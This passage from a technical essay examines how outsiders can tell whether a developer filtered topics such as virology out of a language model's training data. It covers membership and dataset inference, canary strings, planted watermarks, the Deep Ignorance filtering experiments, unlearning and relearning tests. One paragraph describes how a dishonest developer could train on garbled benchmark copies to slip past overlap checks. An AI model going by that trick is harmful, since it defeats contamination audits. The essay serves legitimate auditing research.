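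The best trial used models from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. Randomly selected questions from PIQA, a common-sense benchmark, had been inserted into the models' pretraining data, so the remaining questions formed a fair comparison set. Braun found no reliable trace of the inserted questions, whether they appeared seven times or 50 times. One result at seven copies initially had a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after accounting for uncertainty in the baseline estimate.

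### What a test for absence would need

As with single texts, failing to detect a dataset doesn't show that a developer removed it. Braun's test missed questions the model had been trained on as many as 50 times. In Zarzecki and colleagues' trial, the original dataset inference test missed the Pile's Common Crawl text at all four model sizes. Zhao and colleagues call a result inconclusive when the test fails to reject the hypothesis that the dataset was not used.

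Zarzecki and colleagues come close to arguing from absence. The original test flagged GSM8K's training problems for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models but not for Google's Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on those problems. The test's success on Olmo 2 supports this inference by showing that the test can detect GSM8K in at least one model family, but it doesn't show how often the test would miss GSM8K in Gemma.

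In a proper test for absence, the null hypothesis is that the developer used at least a certain amount of the dataset, and the tester has to reject it. The tester must choose this amount, the minimum effect, in advance. It can't be zero, because no test could rule out the use of a single post.

Anyone stating a minimum effect should also state how often the model saw each text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.60 for a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary sentences from its training data, and 0.83 on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. Even the 0.60 may be too high, because the non-members were the same sentences with one word changed, which can make a sentence less natural.

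Some methods estimate what share of a dataset a developer used, which could help detect a partial filter. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, did this for image generators, with an average error of about six percentage points on one model. They left out the case that matters most here, in which the developer used none of the dataset.

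The tester also needs to measure power, the chance that the test is right when the developer left the dataset out, and to run a positive control, a similar dataset that is known to be in the training data. If the test can't detect the control, its failure to detect the suspect dataset is not evidence that the developer left it out.

### A hypothetical forum

Suppose a lab releases a base model, and an outsider suspects that it excluded a forum where hobbyists discuss home biology experiments. As a positive control, the outsider picks an electronics forum of similar age and size that the lab has named as a source. Both forums have members-only boards that web crawlers can't reach, and the forums' owners agree to share posts from these boards. The outsider takes 2,000 public and 2,000 members-only posts from each forum, all from the same years and each from a different thread.

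The electronics forum gives an AUC of 0.56, about the average for the tests in OLMo-Detect on web pages. If the lab had used only half of the biology forum's public posts, and those posts left traces as strong as the electronics forum's, the biology forum's AUC would be halfway between 0.50 (chance) and 0.56. The outsider therefore sets the minimum effect at 0.53.

The AUC for the biology forum is 0.505 with a standard error of 0.009, so its upper 95% limit is 0.505 + 1.645 × 0.009, or about 0.52. This is below the halfway point of 0.53, so the outsider can reject the hypothesis that the lab used at least half of the posts. The AUC for the electronics forum is also uncertain, but its lower limit of 0.545 would put the halfway point at 0.5225, which is still slightly above 0.52.

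If the lab had used none of the biology forum, this test would rule out that half the posts were used about 95% of the time. With 500 posts in each group, it would do so only about half the time. Ruling out that even a tenth were used would take around 50,000 posts in each group, and at that size a tiny difference in style between the groups could determine the result.

Differences in style could also hide the use of a forum in training. If the public biology posts contain more jargon than the members-only ones, they will be harder to predict, which could cancel the effect of training. The outsider can check for this by running the same comparison on an open model whose public training data contains neither forum. Both AUCs should be close to 0.50 if style has no effect. If the biology forum's AUC is 0.45 on the open model, 0.505 on the lab's model might be a sign that the lab did use the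 forum.

The outsider could also check that biology posts are as detectable as electronics posts by running the test on an open model that trained on both forums. If no such model is available, the outsider could train the released model further on a random half of the biology posts and see whether the test detects them. Braun proposes a version of this with 0 to 32 copies of each text, to find the smallest number that a test can reliably detect. Models remember recent training text better, so further training would probably make the test look more powerful than it is for text from early in pretraining.

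A successful test would be evidence that most of the forum was missing from the training data. To argue for a topic filter, the outsider would still need to find that many biology forums were missing while similar forums on other subjects were present.

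## Verbatim completion and canary strings

Dataset tests combine signals from many texts because each signal is too weak to interpret alone. But a text that the model has memorised can give a strong signal by itself. In a completion test, the tester gives the model the start of a text and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. If a model correctly continues the virology lecture notes for several sentences, the notes, or something very like them, were almost certainly in its training data.

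The evidence is strong because a long text could have continued in so many other ways. Even if there were only four equally plausible tokens at each step, a 50-token passage would have about 10³⁰ possible continuations. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a rough limit on the false positive rate:

false positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations

This makes the simplifying assumption that all continuations are about equally likely, but it explains the usual rules of thumb. The continuation should be long (around 50 tokens) and hard to predict, and the prompt should be short. We learn nothing about a model's training data when it continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" or copies the answer from a long prompt.

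### Completing text that a developer removed

A model can sometimes complete a text even though its developer deleted that text from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often this happens:

1. They trained models of four sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu.
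2. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did this for 76,648 sequences and the largest for 175,813.
3. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data. The weakest filter removed only exact copies. The strictest removed any 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of them.
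4. They trained new models from scratch on the remaining data and repeated the test.

The new models still completed about 40% of the removed sequences after exact removal, and about 1% after the strictest filter. These shares were similar across model sizes.

Near-copies explain most of the surviving completions. The researchers searched the data for text resembling a random sample of these sequences and found near-copies of every one. One removed sequence was a version of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted after "all men", and deleting it left the ordinary wording in the data. Others came from templates, such as family-history pages that are identical except for the surname.

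Short overlaps have a similar effect. A filter that matches ten tokens in a row leaves nine-token fragments of the same passage, and a model can learn the passage from enough of them. The sequences that remained after filtering were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. As the filter became stricter, GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could complete a growing share of them. A tester can also try a text on an unrelated model. If that model completes it too, the text may be predictable or widely copied.

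The strictest filter kept only 69% of the training tokens, compared with 98.4% for a ten-token filter and 99.95% for exact removal. Few developers would give up almost a third of their data to suppress some memorised passages, so the filters they use probably leave many near-copies behind.

Completion can show that content survived, but not that the developer applied no filter. The model trained after exact removal could still recite 40% of the sequences, even though the developer had removed every exact copy. An outsider who tested this model without knowing about the filter might conclude that the developer had never removed the sequences.

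A dishonest developer could also exploit this to train on benchmark questions and still pass a check for overlapping text. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of a text that the models had not seen. Some versions had tokens replaced at random, and others had letters switched between upper and lower case. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to recite one of the texts from versions in which about half the tokens were wrong.

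Completion tests still have some value despite these results. The retraining study used continuations of only 25 tokens, which are easier to produce from a pattern than several sentences of lecture notes. The researchers also found no cases in which a model produced a removed text without similar text or a recognisable pattern to draw on.

### When a model does not complete a text

A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because models forget text and developers often train assistants not to recite training data, or block such output. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times submitted 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly memorised, with examples of near-exact copying. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, found that by May 2024 the articles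 no longer came out word for word. They suspect that additional post-training or output filters were the cause. Someone who ran only the later test could have mistaken the failed completions for the effect of a pretraining filter.

Their own method tests for single words instead of long passages, and it needs only the model's replies. A small language model first identifies words that are hard to predict from context. The tester hides these words one at a time and prompts the target model to fill them in. In one passage, two people hear a knock at the door and sit still with their "radar humming". A model that hasn't memorised the passage is unlikely to produce "radar". The researchers count a passage as memorised if the model recovers at least two such words.

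They tried this on passages from well-known books, which the models had probably trained on, and from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. In the table, precision is the share of flagged passages that came from the well-known books, and recall is the share of passages from those books that the test flagged. Random guessing gives a precision of about 50%.

| Model | Continuing the passage: precision, recall | Filling in surprising words: precision, recall | Filling in characters' names: precision, recall |
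|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57%, 64% | 83%, 64% | 82%, 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53%, 70% | 74%, 11% | 83%, 47% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53%, 35% | 64%, 7% | 76%, 30% |

For GPT-4, testing single words worked clearly better than testing continuations. For the other two models, the surprising-word test missed about nine in ten passages from the well-known books, so a negative result would be almost no evidence about filtering. The positive results are also hard to interpret, because the two groups of books differ in age and fame, and a model could learn a character's name from reviews without training on the book.

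The method worked less well on news. The researchers compared the 100 Times articles with 100 CNN articles published after GPT-4's cutoff date. The most precise version of the test flagged about 14 Times articles and six CNN articles.

Completion tests can also give partial credit. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) sample many continuations of a text and measure how much of the real ending they reproduce. The method reached an AUC of 0.64 for a version of GPT-3.5 on WikiMIA, the benchmark with the date problem. The test worked less well on GPT-4o than on older models. The researchers take this as a sign of improving privacy protection, but it also means that a failed test on a newer assistant is less informative about its training data.

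### The BIG-bench canary string

In 2022, BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, added a canary string to its files. A canary string is a unique string, in this case of hexadecimal digits, that developers can search for to exclude the files from training. Many later benchmarks built their own canary strings around this one, so a filter for the original string would catch their files too.

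A model that can reproduce the string without searching the web must have learned it in training. The string has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so a model could not plausibly guess it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an undated forum post, reports that the string turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The post takes this as a sign that developers had not excluded the marked documents, and one passage is headed "They Trained on Benchmarks".

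Dave Orr, who works on AI at Google, confirmed in a reply that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings. Instead, it removes text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not a canary string is present. Orr considers this the stronger method but would personally use both.

The inference was partly right, since Google did not filter on the string. But the test could not show that Google had left benchmark questions in the data, because a page can contain the string without any questions. A blog post about evaluation might quote it, for example. To find out whether the questions were in the data, a tester would have to test for them directly.

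The two sides still disagree about how well Google's method works. The post's author argues that it misses benchmarks Google didn't think to exclude, online discussions of the answer to a question, and transcripts of models working through problems. Orr replies that the method is designed to catch the discussions and transcripts. This doesn't answer the point about unknown benchmarks, since Google can't search for questions it doesn't have. A canary string marks a file even if nobody at Google has heard of the benchmark, but a canary filter misses any copy of a question if someone has removed the string. Orr would use both methods, which seems clearly better than using either alone.

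It is less clear whether Anthropic filters on canary strings. The post's author thinks the company's public statements often strongly imply that it does, but could not work out from them how the string got into Opus 4.5. Anthropic might not use such a filter, or might apply it only to some sources or stages of training. The filter could also have missed altered copies, such as a string broken across two lines, much as exact removal missed near-copies in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

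More recent descriptions don't settle the matter. Anthropic (2026) gives only "deduplication and classification" as examples of its filtering methods for the training data of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Both companies have released newer generations of models than those in the post, and their filters may have changed.

### Planted strings with a known error rate

The BIG-bench test works only if a model can recite the string. A more sensitive test can detect a planted string that has merely become easier for the model to predict. Its false positive rate is also known exactly, unlike that of tests on ordinary text.

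Suppose a university hides a random nine-digit number in the code of its virology pages, where crawlers will read it but visitors won't. After a lab releases a model, the university draws 9,999 other nine-digit numbers at random and computes the model's loss on all 10,000. The planted number has the fifth-lowest loss. If the model never trained on it, the planted number is just one of 10,000 random numbers and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance of its coming fifth or better is

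p = 5 / 10,000 = 0.0005

A number drawn at random has at most a 5 in 10,000 chance of being in a given model's top five, because only five of the 10,000 numbers can be. This holds even if the model ranks some kinds of numbers higher than others, such as those with repeated digits.

This is why the university must draw the number before training. After training, it could pick a number that happened to have a low loss, even though the model couldn't have trained on it. Existing text such as a course title won't work either, because the university did not choose it at random from equally likely alternatives. The string should also be meaningless and hidden, as Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend, so that other sites have no reason to repeat it.

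Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied what makes such strings detectable. They added random strings to documents, trained models, and measured how many standard deviations the loss on the planted string fell below the average for unused strings. Longer strings were easier to detect because the average loss over many tokens varies less by chance. Planting a string in more documents also helped, but with little gain beyond about 200. Larger models made detection easier, while more training data made it harder.

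They also tested a disguised version of the mark that replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Readers can't see the difference, but the tokenizer breaks the altered words into unusual pieces. With 256 documents, this was about as detectable as a random string of 20 characters. But if many publishers use the disguise at once, their marks weaken one another, because models learn many of the possible substitutions.

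To see whether the results held for a large model, Wei and colleagues looked for cryptographic hashes that people had already put online. These are codes computed from files, and they look like random hexadecimal digits. Many appear in the public training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. They could detect a 128-digit hash with great confidence after only 12 occurrences, while 32-digit hashes gave strong results only after more than 100. They estimate that reliable detection takes about 90 occurrences. Repeats within one document seem to help detection less than copies spread across many documents.

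*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports weaker results for short strings. It describes planting machine-generated sentences in a document to make it easier to detect. Short and medium-length traps did not help, even when repeated 100 times, although the paper concludes that traps can work in models that would not otherwise memorise enough. It targeted models less prone to memorisation, which may explain much of the difference from BLOOM. Traps also have the exact error rate of the ranking test only if the publisher draws them at random from a known set of alternatives.

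If a planted string is repeated, a deduplication step like Olmo 3's might delete it and keep the page around it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting one original sequence along with slightly altered copies, which are harder for a deduplication filter to match. The tester then checks the model for the original.

### Planting strings to test for a topic filter

As with other tests, a model's failure to reproduce a planted string is only weak evidence that the pages containing it were absent from the training data. A publisher could strengthen this evidence by planting strings in two subjects at once. For example, a group of universities could draw 40 random strings, assign 20 to virology pages and 20 to botany pages, and place each string on 90 pages, which would require 1,800 pages per subject.

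When a lab releases a model, the universities test each string with a p-value cut-off of 0.05. They detect 18 of the 20 botany strings but only one of the 20 virology strings, which is about the number expected by chance if the model had trained on none of them. The botany result shows that the test works on this model and that the lab's crawler and parser preserved the strings. The virology result suggests that something removed most of the virology pages.

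This design avoids the main weakness of the forum comparison, which is that virology posts may be harder to predict than botany posts. The tester measures the loss only on the random strings, which have no subject. Both sets of pages should come from the same sites and have similar layouts; otherwise, a quality filter or a difference in crawling could produce the same gap. Even with well-matched pages, a quality filter that happened to penalise virology would look like a topic filter.

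The design also needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide, and it can't be used on models that labs have already trained. A university that wants to know whether future models train on its virology notes would have to plant the strings in them now.

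## Experiments that train models with and without a filter

Researchers can measure a filter's effect by training two models that differ only in whether the filter removed some of the training data. Because they know which model's data was filtered, they can start to replace the invented probabilities in the earlier worked example with measurements.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, first released by O'Brien and colleagues in August 2025, is the fullest public record of such experiments. They trained a set of base models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Filtering left less text, so they repeated a little of it to train the filtered models on the same total. The "unfiltered" model had no topic filter, but DCLM had already been filtered for quality.

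The topic filter uses the 6,178-term blocklist described earlier, with or without the classifier as a second step. The researchers tried several filter strengths.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: blocklist alone at both stages | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: blocklist alone in pretraining, classifier added in midtraining | 8.42% | 4.96% |
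| Extra weak: classifier at both stages, lenient cut-off | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The weak filter is strict despite its name. Its classifier rejects any document it considers at least 1.05% likely to be unsafe, while the extra-weak filter's cut-off is 50%. The blocklist is also very broad. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were not targets.

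O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The general score is the average score on four ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
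| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering cut the multiple-choice score by six to nine points and brought the cloze score down to about chance. It did no visible harm elsewhere, and three of the four filtered models had slightly higher general scores than the unfiltered one.

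### Removing test-taking shortcuts

A model can answer many multiple-choice questions correctly without knowledge of the subject. On the original biology test, always picking the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models scored 50–55% when given the options without the questions. A filtered model can use the same shortcuts, so its score would overstate its knowledge of the subject.

The two versions of the test in the table are meant to prevent this. The multiple-choice version drops the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, leaving 868. In the cloze version, the tester computes the log-probability of each answer without showing the model the other options, adjusts it for length, and counts the answer with the highest adjusted value as the model's choice.

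Without the precautions, an outsider might read the strongly filtered model's 39.9% on the full test as moderate knowledge. The model scored 49% on the questions with shortcuts and only 35% on the rest. Even the 35% probably includes some skilled guessing, because the model scored at chance on the cloze version.

A filter might also remove quiz-like text, and the filtered model could then do badly because it has seen little text in that format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after using the blocklist to remove any on the target subject. Both models improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed near ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

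### Filtering individual tokens

In early 2026, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, using the words on both sides of each one because a word like "virus" can also refer to computers. They then either masked the loss on the marked tokens or removed them by putting a placeholder in each one's place.

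One experiment compared token filtering with removing whole documents by training 521-million-parameter models with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same drop in performance on medicine, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than removing documents did.

They measured the effect of scale by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both fractions shrank as the models grew. The 1/7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because it is below the range of compute they seem to have tested. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it roughly does in this kind of training, their smallest model used about 1/870 of the compute of the largest.

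The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. When they answered consumers' health questions, they nearly always misused medical words. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

### Filters that leave little trace

The experiment that Chen and colleagues ran at Anthropic found a much smaller effect. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, after a classifier had removed harmful CBRN text from the data for one model in each pair. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the score above chance:

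(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly. The researchers could detect a fall of 2.9 points because they had a matching model trained without the filter. An outsider comparing models from two labs probably couldn't tell whether a difference that small came from a filter or from something else that differed between the models.

Another of their filters added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been the best classifier on synthetic test documents. The model trained with this filter scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than the model trained without one. So a developer could truthfully say that it had filtered its data for weapons knowledge, and an outsider who tested the model could still find no sign of the filter.

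Filters meant to change a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge can be even harder to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants built by another team, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered assistant scored 0.00 for compliance with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other scored 0.16. But when the prompt began with a few examples of compliance, the filtered assistant scored 0.85 and the other 0.67. An outsider who ran only the second test would pick the wrong assistant as the filtered one.

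Data added later can also outweigh a filter's effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that removed discussion of AI from some models' pretraining data. Once the developers added synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems, the filter made only a marginal difference to the models' behaviour.

### Starting from the filtered model alone

If a lab had released only the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model, an outsider would see ordinary general scores but a cloze score at chance in one area of biology. That looks suspicious, but the outsider would still need to know what an unfiltered model would have scored.

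Other labs' models are a poor baseline for detecting a filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested six of them, which scored 52–65% on the multiple-choice version and 36–50% on the cloze version. Their own unfiltered model scored 43% and 36%. It trails Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21 points on multiple choice, more than twice the effect of any of the filters. An outsider who used Llama as the baseline would have wrongly concluded that the unfiltered model was filtered. Llama probably scored higher because it was trained on far more data.

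The cloze version does better here, since none of the other six models came close to chance. But a model can also score at chance because it is small. Rathi and Radford tried their medical exams on smaller models and found that even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the results to mean anything.

A filtered model differs from a weak one in how its performance varies across subjects. The outsider could adapt Rathi and Radford's compute comparison to measure this, by finding which model in an unfiltered family predicts each subject's text equally well. A weak model should match a small member of the family on every subject, while a model with a medical filter should match a large one on physics and a much smaller one on medicine. However, an unusual mix of websites in the training data could produce the same uneven pattern, and the method needs a family of unfiltered models trained on similar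 text.

Comparing several sizes of a lab's model might help distinguish a topic filter from a quality filter. Rathi and Radford's topic filter had a larger effect on larger models. By contrast, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that the performance gap between training on filtered and unfiltered web data closes for large models trained long enough. If both trends hold, a gap that widens with model size points towards a topic filter. This is speculative because the second study examined general performance, not knowledge of one subject.

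Someone with the weights could also look at how the model represents the subject. Rathi and Radford trained probes on their models' internal activity and found that probes on the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered ones, but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. This pattern might be a useful sign of a filter, though nobody has tested it on models with undisclosed data.

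A filter's strength is much harder to infer than its presence. With 868 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models' multiple-choice scores is about 2.3 points. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model leads the strongly filtered one by 7.6 points, more than three standard errors. The four filtered models score within 2.8 points of one another, and the order of the strongly and weakly filtered models reverses between the two versions of the test. An outsider could not tell from these scores whether the developer had used the classifier or at which stage.

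Damage to neighbouring subjects may be a better sign of how strict the filter was. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, stricter filters also made the models worse at text outside medicine. An outsider could look for this damage in subjects close to the suspected topic, but would again need an unfiltered model to measure it.

### Absent or suppressed knowledge

A developer can also train a model on a subject and then suppress the knowledge, a process called unlearning. The model may fail the same quiz questions as a filtered model, even though the developer removed nothing from the pretraining data.

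Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models to find out which tests can detect the difference. The experiment used two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, and 156 invented people, each with a birth city drawn from a list of 12.

1. One version of each model learned the birth cities of 108 people.
2. A second version, the "absent" one, learned the same material without 48 of those people.
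3. A third version learned all 108, and Kaleem then trained it to stop giving the answers for the 48. This training changed only the upper layers, so the lower ones still held the facts.

The table shows how well each test separated the suppressed models from the absent ones.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the model gives the right city | 0.51–0.58 |
| How well it learns the rest of the 48 after training on half of them | 0.65–0.80 |
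| Probes on internal activity | about 0.8–0.9 |
| Reading a prediction from the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 |

Ordinary questions were nearly useless for telling the absent and suppressed versions of GPT-2 apart, but their token probabilities differed. The absent version gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0, and the two suppressed versions gave it −46 and −28. Never having learned where somebody was born would not explain such low probabilities for the true answer. Part of the drop came from general damage to the suppressed models, which also gave lower probabilities for people whom no model had learned about.

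Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, also found that suppression tends to push models past the level of a model that was never taught the material. Some other unlearning methods stayed much closer to a model retrained without the data, so overshooting is a better sign of crude suppression than of careful suppression. Checking for it also requires a never-taught model for comparison, which is easy to make for facts about invented people but very expensive for virology.

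Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, avoided that expense by measuring how consistently a model's internal activity shifts when a question names a particular subject. In all ten models they tested, the shifts were more consistent for Harry Potter than for fictitious authors invented for a benchmark. But a filtered model has usually read plenty of text closely related to the missing subject, unlike a model asked about an invented author. The researchers say the ideal check would be a model trained without the concept, which was out of their reach. The Deep Ignorance models, which are free to download, could provide something close to it.

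### Relearning speed

Another way to separate the two is to train the model on the missing subject and measure how quickly it learns it. If the knowledge is still in the model, relearning should be fast.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia. One filter removed biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The filtered models needed 85 million and 92 million tokens, respectively, to catch up with the unfiltered one. A model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU, a common unlearning method, needed 13 million. The number of tokens needed therefore clearly distinguished filtering from unlearning, but barely distinguished the two filters.

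Later work shows that slow relearning doesn't prove a developer used a filter. Shilov and colleagues also trained a model on the biology articles, but confined what it learned from them to a small set of weights, which they then set to zero. This model needed 92 million tokens to relearn the material, the same as the strictly filtered model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to train their models against medical text. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up as a model with only a document filter. Both models had the same document filter, so the difference came from the training against medical text.

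Their filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, compared with tens of millions in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, subjects and definitions of catching up. An outsider therefore needs a matched model to judge whether a relearning time is short or long.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's weights can be rewritten so that its outputs stay identical but it learns at a different speed. Rewriting the Deep Ignorance models in this way could remove the filtered model's apparent slowness at relearning, or make the unfiltered model the slower one. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on something unrelated to the training data. The paper's training runs were much shorter than the original ones, so they don't show what would happen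 over 10,000 steps.

Training on unrelated text is probably a better test. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Hazardous biology knowledge quickly returned in models that had learned it and then had it suppressed, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles can't have taught this biology, so its return is strong evidence that the models already had it. If nothing returns, the developer may have used a filter or a more durable kind of suppression.

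### A blind test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which model was which when they chose and interpreted their tests. A test that hid the labels would better measure what outsiders can infer, but nobody appears to have published one. Kaleem's experiment comes closest because its models have known histories, but the labels weren't hidden. The following design is a proposal.

1. An organiser chooses ten subjects and trains a dozen base models. For each model, a random draw decides which subjects a filter removes and how strictly. Some models get no topic filter.
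2. The organiser mixes in decoys that could be mistaken for filtered models, such as a smaller model, one with a harsher quality filter, one trained on different websites, and one that learned a subject and then had it suppressed.
3. Auditors receive the models under code names. For every model and subject, they state the probability that a topic filter removed the subject, and how strict they think the filter was.
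4. The organiser scores each probability by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if there was a filter and 0 if not. An auditor who says 80% scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so auditors need a lower average than that to show any skill.

Using ten subjects means the test needs far fewer models, because a dozen models yield 120 judgements. If 60 of these concern unfiltered subjects and the auditors raise no false alarms, their underlying false positive rate is probably below 5%. This assumes the judgements are independent, which is somewhat generous when several concern the same model.

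Separate teams could try to infer the filter using only the model's text, its token probabilities, or its full weights, to show how much each level of access helps. Another team could receive a matching model trained without the filter. If only that team did well, it would suggest that outsiders are held back mostly by the lack of a fair comparison rather than by poor tests.

The Deep Ignorance suite has 18 models with different filters and safeguards, enough for a rough trial. But auditors could identify the models by comparing them with the public copies, so a proper test needs unreleased models. Pretraining for Deep Ignorance cost $476,000 in total. Models of one or two billion parameters would be much cheaper to train, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this is about the smallest size at which exam scores can reveal a missing subject.

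## Comparing likelihoods across and within released models

Outsiders studying a released model almost never have a matching version trained without the suspected filter. Some instead compare the probabilities that the released model and another lab's model give to each word in a text. If a developer removed most text about deportation, for example, its model should give the word "deportation" a lower probability than other models do, even where the word fits well.

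### How likelihood-gap probing works

1. The tester chooses charged words that a topic filter might have made rarer, such as slurs or sexual terms.
2. For each word, the tester writes several sentence openings that it would naturally continue.
3. The tester runs each opening through the model under study, called the target, and records the probability of the charged word.
4. The tester does the same with a reference model, preferably one whose public training data contains plenty of such text.
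5. The tester subtracts the target's log-probability from the reference model's and averages the result over many sentences.

Suppose the reference model gives a charged word a probability of 0.08 and the target gives it 0.002. The likelihood gap is ln(0.08 / 0.002) = ln 40, or about 3.7 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

The target may also give lower probabilities to words that nobody would filter. The tester can allow for this by measuring the gap for similar neutral words and subtracting it.

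| Word | Reference model | Target | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | 0.08 | 0.002 | 3.7 |
| Matched neutral | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.9 |

The charged word is 40 times less likely in the target model than in the reference model, and the neutral word is 2.5 times less likely. Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves a factor of 16, or about 2.8 nats, to explain.

The result depends heavily on which neutral words the tester picks. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined the probabilities that several model families gave to words in more than 150,000 sentence contexts from FineWeb. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation: how common a word is, how likely it is after the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. A neutral word should match the charged word on all three. The tester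 has to measure them in outside text, because a filter would have changed them in the target's own training data. Slurs will be hard to match, since few neutral words are used in the same way.

The neutral words should also start from a similar probability, because post-training can concentrate a model's probability on its preferred answer. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) prompted two Olmo 2 models for the current year. The models gave their preferred answer an average probability of about 6% after pretraining and 53–60% after training on example conversations. If one word rises from 6% to 60%, the others share 40% instead of 94%. Each would then show a gap of about 0.85 nats without any filter, provided they all shrink in proportion.

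Tokenizers can distort the comparison too. One model may treat "deportation" as a single token, while another splits it into "deport" and "ation". If the second model gives "deport" a probability of 0.05 and then "ation" a probability of 0.6, the whole word has a probability of 0.03. A tester who recorded only the first piece would also count the probability of "deported" and "deporting".

### The "flinch" study

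In April 2026, the website Morgin.ai published a study of this kind, titled "Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want". An uncensored model is one that someone has altered to stop it refusing requests. The study grew out of a plan to bet on which words Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, would use in her briefings. In *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, llmmadness, who wrote the study under that pseudonym, describes fine-tuning an uncensored model to imitate her. The model kept replacing her charged words with softer ones.

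The study then measured this directly, using over 1,100 words and about 4,400 sentence contexts, roughly four per word. The words fell into six categories, including sexual language and criticism of China, America and Europe. The baseline was Pythia-12B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The other models included Olmo 2, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b.

The study calls the missing probability the "flinch", which the benchmark's GitHub listing defines as how much a model lowers a charged word's probability "when it is the obvious next token in a sentence".

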